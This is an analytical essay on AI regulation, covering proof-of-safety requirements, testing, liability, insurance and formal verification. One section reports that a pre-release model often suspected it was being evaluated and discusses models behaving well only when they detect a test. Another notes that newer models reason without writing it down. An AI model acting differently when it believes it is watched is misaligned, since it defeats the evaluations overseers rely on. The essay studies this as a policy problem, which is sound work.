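The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. Under the framework, the evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, so a developer could release a model between reviews based on its own tests.

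Anthropic leaves open how the government should block a model. In one option, the agency could act only if an assessment was missing, was badly done or had found a significant risk, and not on its own view of the danger. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but an inconclusive assessment would leave the model on sale. Anthropic's own quick tests of biological knowledge have already become inconclusive.

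The FAA relies on calculation as well as tests. Under its guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure of a system should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not confirm a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. The nuclear industry uses the same method, but it doesn't yet work for neural networks.

There is also a shortage of people to do the testing. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the related criticism that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's plan for a federal law depend on prerequisites the plan does not state.

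### Evaluation while people use the system

Some critics of requiring proof also distrust tests before release. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that regulation should focus on what AI systems do in use. He points out that an AI system's behaviour depends on its task, its tools and its surroundings, and that nobody can list all the combinations in advance. With 1,000 tasks, 200 tools and 50 settings, there would be 10 million combinations. Each new tool would add another 50,000, and some of those tools may not exist when the tester certifies the system.

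Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a minimum and put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment after release. Anything illegal for a person would also be illegal for an AI system, but regulation would go no further. Companies whose systems had more autonomy and influence would have heavier duties. Stoica has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded and chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models by having users compare their answers.

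Monitoring a model after deployment can reveal rare harms that testing beforehand would probably miss. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If people then send the model a billion requests a day, the harm will happen about 1,000 times on the first day, and a monitor that detects even a small share of the cases will find it.

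How soon a developer needs to discover a fault depends on the harm it could cause. A company can correct bad tax advice and compensate the customers. If the model has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon, finding out on the first day after release may be too late. A developer also cannot take back a model that it has let the public download.

Stoica's comparison with people has the same weakness. Society doesn't imprison people just because they could commit crimes, but it does restrict who can buy explosives. Continuous evaluation adds a lot to testing before release, but it is a poor substitute for that testing when a single failure could be catastrophic.

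### What the law requires in December 2026

Current law requires much less than Amodei asks for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest American state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that match what companies already do have become law.

| Measure | Status | Safety tests | Outside check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Required for models with systemic risk | Not required by the Act itself | The European Commission can request restriction or withdrawal |
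| California's SB 53 | In force | Those in the developer's own framework | Not required, but developers must disclose its extent | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Those in the developer's own framework | Not required | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Government tests of cyber capabilities | Voluntary access for the government | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Those in the developer's own framework | Yearly audits, plus assessments of the largest developers | Emergency orders |

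The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must keep technical documents, inform companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test it (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, but one that refuses a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

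California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Violations cost up to $1 million each. Anthropic endorsed the bill but wanted it to require more detail about developers' tests. New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that prohibition and follows California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois bill goes further by calling for annual third-party safety audits, according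 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

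As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor that reports at least every six months. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this standard, unlike a fixed limit on risk, a model with large enough benefits could pass even if it carried a substantial chance of disaster.

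The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only internally. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, whereas a proof requirement would make the developer show that its system was safe.

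The bill would also be slow to take effect. The government would have 180 days to write the rules for assessors, and developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire one. Even if the bill passed in January 2027 and the first licence was issued as soon as the rules were due, the largest developers could wait until mid-2028 to hire an assessor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on the same subjects. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), Anthropic opposes blocking state laws unless Congress passes a "rigorous" federal one.

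### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies have begun to allow closer inspection than the law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them with the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

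These assessors can see much more than an outsider who tests a finished model. But they depend on the company's permission and lack the legal powers of a bank examiner. Redactions can also remove the information readers most need. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

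A law could correct part of this. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators comment publicly on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department see the full assessment and decide whether the developer had removed too much from the public version.

### Models that suspect a test

Better access does not answer Tegmark and Omohundro's objection that a test can reveal a danger but never show that none remains. Their objection is stronger if the system can recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be under evaluation. A model that suspects this may still behave the same way in real use, but a tester who sees it behave well cannot tell whether it is safe or behaves well only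 when it thinks it is being tested, and repeating the test won't settle the question.

Continuous evaluation reduces this problem because real requests are harder to mistake for tests, but the developer learns about bad behaviour only after it has begun. A proof about each action avoids the problem for the actions it covers. In the travel example, the Airlock would reject a forbidden booking whether or not the agent treated the request as a test.

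Supporters of testing can reply that a proof also fails if its model of the world is wrong, as it would if the travel family's payment company overcharged. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about formal verification also concern this gap between the model and the world. People can find out whether a world model is accurate only by observing the world and testing the model against it, so a proof requirement would still depend on tests.

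The reply shows that proof cannot replace testing, but a proof has the advantage of listing assumptions that an outsider can check. Test results come with no such list for a neural network that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. This is a good reason to require proofs for the narrow systems where engineers can supply them, though general-purpose models would still depend on tests.

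## The case for liability and insurance instead of a mandate

Under a testing law or a proof requirement, the government decides in advance what evidence of safety a developer must have. Liability law leaves that choice to the developer and makes it pay if its system harms someone. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to buy any assurance, including a proof, that costs less than the damages it would avoid.

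In the invented example from the market section, an unverified system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster, and a $2 billion proof cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent. Suppose for now that the developer could pay for all the damage. It would expect to pay $10 billion in damages without the proof, but $3 billion in total with it ($2 billion for the proof and $1 billion in expected damages), so it would buy the proof.

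Now suppose that a set of tests costs $0.3 billion and halves the original risk, for a total of $5.3 billion. The proof is still the better choice if it costs $2 billion, but if it costs $6 billion, its total is $7 billion and the developer would choose the tests. Either way, the developer's cheapest option is also the cheapest for society, and no regulator has to know what a proof costs. A mandate would require the proof even at $6 billion.

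In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A developer usually knows its own systems better than a regulator does, which favours liability, but it could also cause a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, which favours regulation.

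### Negligence and strict liability

Courts mostly apply the negligence rule, under which a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the court requires. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

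If a court treated the proof in the example as the standard of care, a developer could avoid all liability by spending $2 billion on it. But the developer would not pay for the $1 billion of harm that the verified system would still be expected to cause. The developer would therefore deploy a system worth $2.5 billion, even though the proof and the remaining harm together cost society $3 billion. Strict liability would prevent this by making the developer pay for the remaining harm.

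Negligence is also hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not deploying the system doesn't count as one. Since nobody can yet prove a general-purpose model safe, a victim could hardly argue that a reasonable developer would have done so. The negligence rule would therefore encourage developers to prove safety mainly for narrow systems, where proof is already practical.

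Weil wants strict liability for harms caused by the unpredictable and uncontrollable properties of advanced AI. Courts could extend their existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, or legislatures could instruct them to. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

Other legal scholars are more cautious about strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could raise the cost of insuring people against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to them. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would apply it only where someone can reduce the risk and insure what remains. AI financial advice doesn't meet that condition, because a market crash hits many customers at once and no adviser can prevent it.

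### Developers that cannot pay

The developer in the original example skipped the proof because it owns only $50 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company in this position may also engage in an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile at all.

The table shows the developer's expected costs, in billions of dollars, under different rules. Liability is strict in every row, and insurers charge a premium equal to the damages they expect to pay.

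| Rule | Cost without the proof | Cost with the proof | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay in full | 10 | 3 | Buys the proof |
| Developer owns 50 | 0.5 | 2.05 | Skips it |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer can check the proof | 10 | 3 | Buys the proof |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer cannot check it | 10 | 12 | Skips it |
| Damages capped at 16 | 0.16 | 2.02 | Skips it |

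Compulsory insurance gives the developer the right incentive only if the insurer can tell whether it has taken care. If the insurer can't, it assumes the developer hasn't and charges $10 billion either way, so the developer gains nothing by spending another $2 billion on a proof. The premium would still stop the developer from deploying a system worth less than $10 billion. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may work better in this case, because an insured company has less of its own money at risk. The disadvantage is that such a rule also excludes some companies whose activities would be worthwhile.

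Shavell points out that insurers can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its staff. A formal proof is more like the device because a small program can check it, and this is a good argument for combining insurance with proof. The insurer would still have to judge the specification and the world model, which is much harder.

The law would not have to require full cover. If the developer had $250 billion of insurance on top of its own $50 billion, it and its insurer would together have $300 billion at stake. The proof pays for itself at $222 billion, so the developer would buy the proof if the insurer lowered the premium to reflect the reduced risk.

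Full liability would also stop the race described in the market section, where two developers each skipped a $0.2 billion verification to win a $10 billion prize. A developer that skipped verification would win the prize but expect to pay $10 billion in damages, so it would expect to earn nothing. If both verified, each would expect to earn $3.8 billion. Each would verify regardless of what the other did, as long as it could pay the damages.

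### Damages for a near-miss

Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for the risk of catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation to reflect the expected cost of the related catastrophe.

In the example, the developer could pay $50 billion towards a $1,000 billion disaster, leaving $950 billion unpaid. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the expected unpaid harm is $9.5 billion. Suppose the same faults also have a 20 per cent chance of causing a near-miss that does $100 million of damage. For expected punitive damages to equal the expected unpaid harm, a court would have to award $47.5 billion after a near-miss. If the proof cut both probabilities to a tenth, it would save the developer $8.55 billion in expected punitive damages, more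 than four times what the proof cost.

The method works only if near-misses are much more likely than catastrophes. If the chance of a near-miss were only 2 per cent, punitive damages would have to be $475 billion, which the developer could not pay. Because it could lose no more than its $50 billion in either event, the proof would reduce its expected liability by only about $1.35 billion, too little to justify buying it. Weil accepts this limitation in *The limits of liability* (2024), explaining that developers would have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that was unlikely to give any warning.

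Developers might also find cheap ways to prevent the near-misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to a comment on his proposal. He would set punitive damages according to how much the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened and decide how closely that disaster was related to the accident in the case. Regulators setting a limit on risk would face much the same problem.

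Existing American law doesn't allow such awards, because punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct and no precedent bases them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because courts can't announce a policy before a case reaches them. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' capabilities became more dangerous. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it before training or deploying a model.

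### What insurers cover

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Several kinds of liability policy already cover harm from AI without mentioning it, which Abraham and Sharkey call "silent" insurance. They expect policies written specifically for AI to grow like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

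Some insurers are reducing silent cover, which is cover for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for some policies for company directors and professionals. These exclusions could leave businesses uninsured, but they also create demand for separate AI policies whose price reflects the risk.

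A few such policies exist. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which calls for independent audits and tests that attack the agent. Neither company requires a formal proof for cover. These policies suit ordinary business losses and are far too small for the disaster in the example. Without a proof, full insurance for that one developer would cost $10 billion, about 60 per cent of the whole American cyber insurance business.

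The United States has dealt with potentially uninsurable accidents before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear power station must buy private insurance, now about $500 million in coverage per site. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability stops there, and Congress decides whether victims should receive more.

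This arrangement secures money for victims, but a cap at that level would give an AI developer little reason to buy a $2 billion proof, as the last row of the table shows. Nuclear operators also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before they can run a reactor, so the nuclear scheme is a precedent for adding insurance to a mandate and gives little support for replacing the mandate with insurance.

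### California's SB 813 and the retreat from immunity

A safe harbour reduces a company's liability if it meets a stated standard, which could reward proof of safety without requiring it. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind. Private organisations approved by the state would certify AI systems, and certification would protect companies in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

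| Version | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the victim can offer evidence against this |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how the bill's first version could have gone wrong. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, but the family cannot sue either the company or the software's developer. The committee also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients.

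According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill stalled that year, and its sponsor, Fathom, planned to return with a different form of legal protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) includes the final wording on audits among its amendments. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to use one of the approved organisations, now called independent verification organisations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has another year to write the rules for approving these organisations.

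California has therefore adopted the verifiers without the safe harbour. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in a House committee in May 2026, would provide one. According to the Ohio General Assembly's analysis, the bill would create a presumption against liability for harm caused by a verified system, though a victim could try to rebut it. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot programme.

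A safe harbour is worth no more to a company than the liability it removes. Complete immunity would spare the developer with $50 billion only $0.5 billion in expected damages, so the developer would still refuse to pay $2 billion for a proof. The reward is weakest for the companies whose potential harm most exceeds their assets.

### Harm outside a verified specification

SB 813 doesn't mention formal proof, but a legislature could offer similar protection to a developer that proved its system met an approved specification. Suppose a company proves that its DNA synthesiser will never print any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. A customer then prints a dangerous sequence that is not on the list, and people die.

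Under a rule like the first version of SB 813, the victims' families would receive nothing from the company, even if it knew the list was out of date. Under a rebuttable presumption, they could use that knowledge as evidence against it. If the proof were only one piece of evidence, as an audit is under the law California passed, the court could also ask whether relying on the list had been reasonable.

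A legislature could limit the safe harbour to harms that the specification forbids. The company would then have to pay in the DNA case. But if a proof is valid, a forbidden harm can happen only if something the proof relies on fails, such as the world model, the checker or the hardware. The safe harbour would therefore excuse the developer from paying for those failures and give it less reason to look for them.

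In the example, the verified system still causes $1 billion of expected harm. Suppose monitoring it after release would cost $0.2 billion and halve that harm. A liable developer that could pay damages in full would buy the monitoring, because it would save $0.5 billion in expected damages. An immune developer would have no financial reason to buy it. A better safe harbour might exempt verified systems from punitive damages but still require the developer to compensate victims. The developer would then have a reason both to buy the proof and to watch for problems the proof missed.

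### Hidden origins and harm beyond compensation

Omohundro argues that liability will fail once powerful AI is widely available, because victims won't know whom to sue. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, which had more than a billion downloads when he wrote. People can retrain such models on ordinary graphics cards, and someone who uses a model for a cyberattack can stay anonymous or frame someone else. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the problem of the disappearing defendant and distinguish it from the problem of a defendant who appears in court but cannot pay.

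If victims can trace only some of the harm, courts can increase the damages in the cases they do trace. Shavell shows that if a company will have to pay for harm it causes with probability q, multiplying the damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. If victims could trace one case in four, courts would award four times the harm. But larger awards make it more likely that the company can't pay, and they don't help if nobody can ever trace the system.

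Omohundro himself describes a way to trace more systems. Social media sites, software providers and drone makers could refuse AI models that lacked a reliable record of who made and modified them, and cloud providers could help create those records. He accepts that courts could then assess liability within the tracked part of the internet, but he would rather prevent the harm.

The best reply to Omohundro is that a person who can run an untraceable model on an unregulated computer can also run it without a proof. To stop that person, the authorities would have to control the hardware or the places where AI acts, and they could use the same control points to check a system's origin. Prevention still has an advantage at those points, because a drone that rejects an unproven command does no damage even if nobody discovers who sent it.

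Harm that nobody can compensate is a more serious problem for liability, as Weil recognises. No one can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible. Weil adds that liability has little influence on governments or on foreign developers without assets in the country where the harm occurs. It also handles diffuse harms such as election interference poorly. He nevertheless argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives.

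In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and companies can escape some of their liability. For AI, liability could cover most traceable harms that companies and their insurers can afford, while mandatory precautions could address catastrophes that might happen without a near-miss first. Weil is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much to reduce the risk of such catastrophes.

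## Whether a proof requirement would ban general-purpose AI

Liability law lets a company deploy a model that nobody can prove safe, as long as the company pays for the harm. A proof requirement would not, which leads to a simple objection:

1. The law would let a company deploy an AI system only with a proof that the system is safe.
2. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe.
3. So nobody could lawfully deploy a general-purpose model.

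The conclusion follows from the premises, so a supporter of the rule has to find a way to prove more, ask for proof of something easier, or accept the ban.

### An argument from 2023

People were already having this argument a few months before Tegmark and Omohundro published their scheme. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) objected to language model testers' habit of assuming that a model was safe if they found no evidence of danger. Akash wanted companies to show beyond reasonable doubt that their models were safe. A year later, Wasil and colleagues developed a similar demand into numerical limits on risk.

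One reader replied that requiring proof of safety amounted to a ban on all AI development, since nobody knew what such a proof would look like, and that anyone who wanted a ban should say so. Akash thought the two policies were quite different, and that regulators could be flexible about evidence, for example by accepting an argument about how the company had trained the model. But Akash admitted that researchers could not yet say concretely what evidence would be enough. Another reader preferred the term "burden of evidence" and doubted that "proof" would ever be the right word.

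The first reader also predicted that if officials applied the rule loosely, companies might submit a 6,000-page "proof" to satisfy a government office, which only large companies could afford to do. Or they might prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

A proof of a narrow safety property is easy to produce. For example, a filter that deletes every word on a list will always block those words, whatever the model writes. A company could attach this filter to any model and obtain a valid proof without making the model any less dangerous. Whether a proof requirement would ban general-purpose AI therefore depends on how much the specification has to cover.

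### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever sends a certain message. It shows that no single procedure can always tell correctly whether a program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. At first, this seems to rule out proving that an AI is safe.

Suppose an inspection program could always tell whether another program ever sends the message "launch". For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P with its messages blocked, then sends "launch" if P finishes. Inspecting the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the inspection program cannot exist.

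A developer can still prove a property of one particular program. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that adds two numbers and then stops will never send "launch". A proof requirement needs only proofs of this kind, because each developer supplies one for its own program and the regulator never has to classify every possible program.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights accepts prompts of limited length and does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so in principle someone could test every prompt. The obstacle is the number of prompts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A developer can avoid testing them all only if the model has some structure that a short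 proof can use.

### Verifying the network itself

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, doesn't think today's networks offer such a structure. He wants formal verification to be part of the work on AI safety, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he calls a model's weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

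Engineers also cannot simplify the problem by treating the weights as exact numbers, because the proof would then describe a different network from the one that runs. Computers round numbers, which breaks the ordinary rules of arithmetic. In one common format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, although the exact answer is 1.

Omohundro replies that researchers have proved limits on the outputs of simpler networks. One method calculates a range that each value must lie in. Suppose two inputs, x and y, are each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x + y, which lies between 0 and 2, and another computes x − y, which lies between −1 and 1. If a third unit adds the two results, the method gives a range of −1 to 3. But the sum is always 2x, which lies between 0 and 2, so the proven range is correct but twice as wide as necessary. If the same thing happened at each of 50 layers,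 the final range would be about a million billion times too wide. Better methods keep track of how the values are related and give narrower ranges, but Omohundro doesn't expect them to work for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the weights, and says her approach doesn't try to guarantee anything about large models. So if the law required a proof about the model itself, the leading supporters and critics would both expect it to ban the leading general-purpose systems.

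Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that an AI could turn a trained network into a readable program, which people or machines could then verify. That would draw on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Akash's post gave a nearly full understanding of a model's decisions as one example of sufficient evidence. But two of the leading research teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

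Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), but it now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while there has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

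These decisions don't show that the goal is impossible. Lindsey's reason is partly urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and developers need some way to inspect it now. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to do most of the extraction, and a stronger AI might succeed where human researchers struggled. But a legislature that passed a proof requirement today could not rely on that. Even a useful text summary of a network's activity would not prove how the network behaves.

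### How cheap proofs have become

AI has made much faster progress in writing proofs. The vericoding success rates from September 2025 count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model Bursuc and colleagues tested in each language solved 68 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 31 per cent in the version of Rust and 18 per cent in Lean. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

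Later results depend heavily on how people use the models. In May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The best model solved 24.6 per cent, and most of the models improved only slightly on their predecessors. Models that reason, use tools and correct their own mistakes do far better. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in an ordinary coding tool, proved 93 of 100 theorems from existing software-verification projects. With better search tools and a second AI session to review each proof, it proved all 100, for $62 in total. Twelve of those proofs would have failed a stricter rule about which unproved assumptions a proof may use, in some cases because the projects' own code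 already relied on such assumptions.

The same system, using a different model, also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university mathematics competition problems. The average cost was $4.72 per problem. In August 2025, a leading system had solved a little over half of them.

AI agents can also produce very long proofs. In the longest example that *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved six theorems about the calculus of constructions, a small formal language for writing programs and proofs. The result fills 233 files and about 28,600 lines of Lean. A person gave the model strategic guidance and helped it recover from technical faults. A second development, about equations and inequalities, took about 1,500 lines.

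The objection that proofs take too much human labour is therefore much weaker than it was. But in each case, the agents had a definite statement to prove. One of the six theorems, for example, is that every program that obeys the language's rules eventually stops, and each of those terms has an exact definition. Nobody can state "this model is safe" with the same precision.

Proving most of a specification would not be enough either. *Vero* (2026), a test in which agents build whole verified software projects, counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Otherwise an agent could score well by proving the easy ones, while its code might violate one it left unproved. A regulator would need the same rule, because a developer that had proved 99 of 100 safety clauses might have left out the one its system violates.

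### What AI has not yet learned to specify

Specifications can go wrong even for short programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, a valid proof established something other than what people intended. The intended behaviour of these programs was at least fairly clear, which is rarely true of a general-purpose model.

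Andrew Dickson thinks the larger difficulty is the world model. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

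Dickson expects proofs to be least useful against the threats that matter most, because those threats involve people. If a law required proof that a chatbot will not spread misinformation, the developer would have to model the minds of the people its answers reach. But it can't know who they are, because a user might keep an answer private, post it online or put it in a political speech. Misinformation is also hard to specify, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data needed to model people's minds. Google's researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data in mapping a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

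Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the whole framework of world model, specification and verifier moves the problem without solving it, because the developer now has to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann answers these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*:

| Criticism | Ammann's reply |
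|---|---|
| A proof covers a model, not the world | Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model puts them where others can examine them |
| Real systems allow only estimates, never guarantees | A proof can set an upper limit on a probability without promising zero risk |
| Nobody can collect complete data | A model can state a range, for example that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and be right without knowing the exact value |
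| Nobody can specify safety in full | Engineers can specify which states a particular system must avoid, without defining everything people value |
| AI will help with modelling too late | AI assistants can soon draft parts of a model and find examples that expose its gaps, while people check the result |

Ammann's replies work well for a power grid, where engineers know which variables matter and can measure them. They work much less well for chatbots, which she excludes from the approach.

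Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, and later results have shown he was right. But he expected major help with modelling to come only from AI far beyond human experts, because experts have already spent millions of hours on such models. Ammann expected it sooner. The past year's benchmarks don't settle this disagreement, because they mostly measure whether an AI can prove a given statement. An AI might well draft a plausible model of how people respond to advice, but someone would still have to establish that the model left out no dangerous response.

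### Proving actions instead of models

A law could avoid the problem of proving safety from a model's weights by requiring a proof about each action, as the Airlock does in the travel example. Omohundro gives this answer to Hatfield-Dodds. With such a gatekeeper, a company could use an unproven general-purpose model to book hotels, write software to a specification or control machines.

But a gatekeeper can check only effects that someone has specified, so it could not check most conversation. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work AI could do if the proposal was to use it only for tasks with formally verifiable answers. Nobody in the discussion offered an estimate, although the severity of the rule depends largely on that share.

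Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from any message that contains less than a certain amount of information, but admitted that nobody knows the right amount. Ordinary text would quickly exceed a small limit. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 17 bits, so about 60 tokens, or two or three sentences, could convey 1,000 bits. A law that relied on gatekeepers would therefore allow general-purpose models to do some kinds of work but would probably ban them as chatbots.

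### Exempting narrow uses and weaker models

Legislators could instead require proofs only for certain uses, such as running a water system, and regulate chatbots through testing. General-purpose models would remain legal, but the proof requirement would no longer directly protect anyone from them.

The boundary would also be hard to maintain. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent. Someone asks the tool for the best next action, has a program carry it out, and repeats. A law that exempted question-answering tools would need another rule about what people connect them to. Omohundro agrees that this is a danger and sees it as a reason to put gatekeepers around machines and infrastructure.

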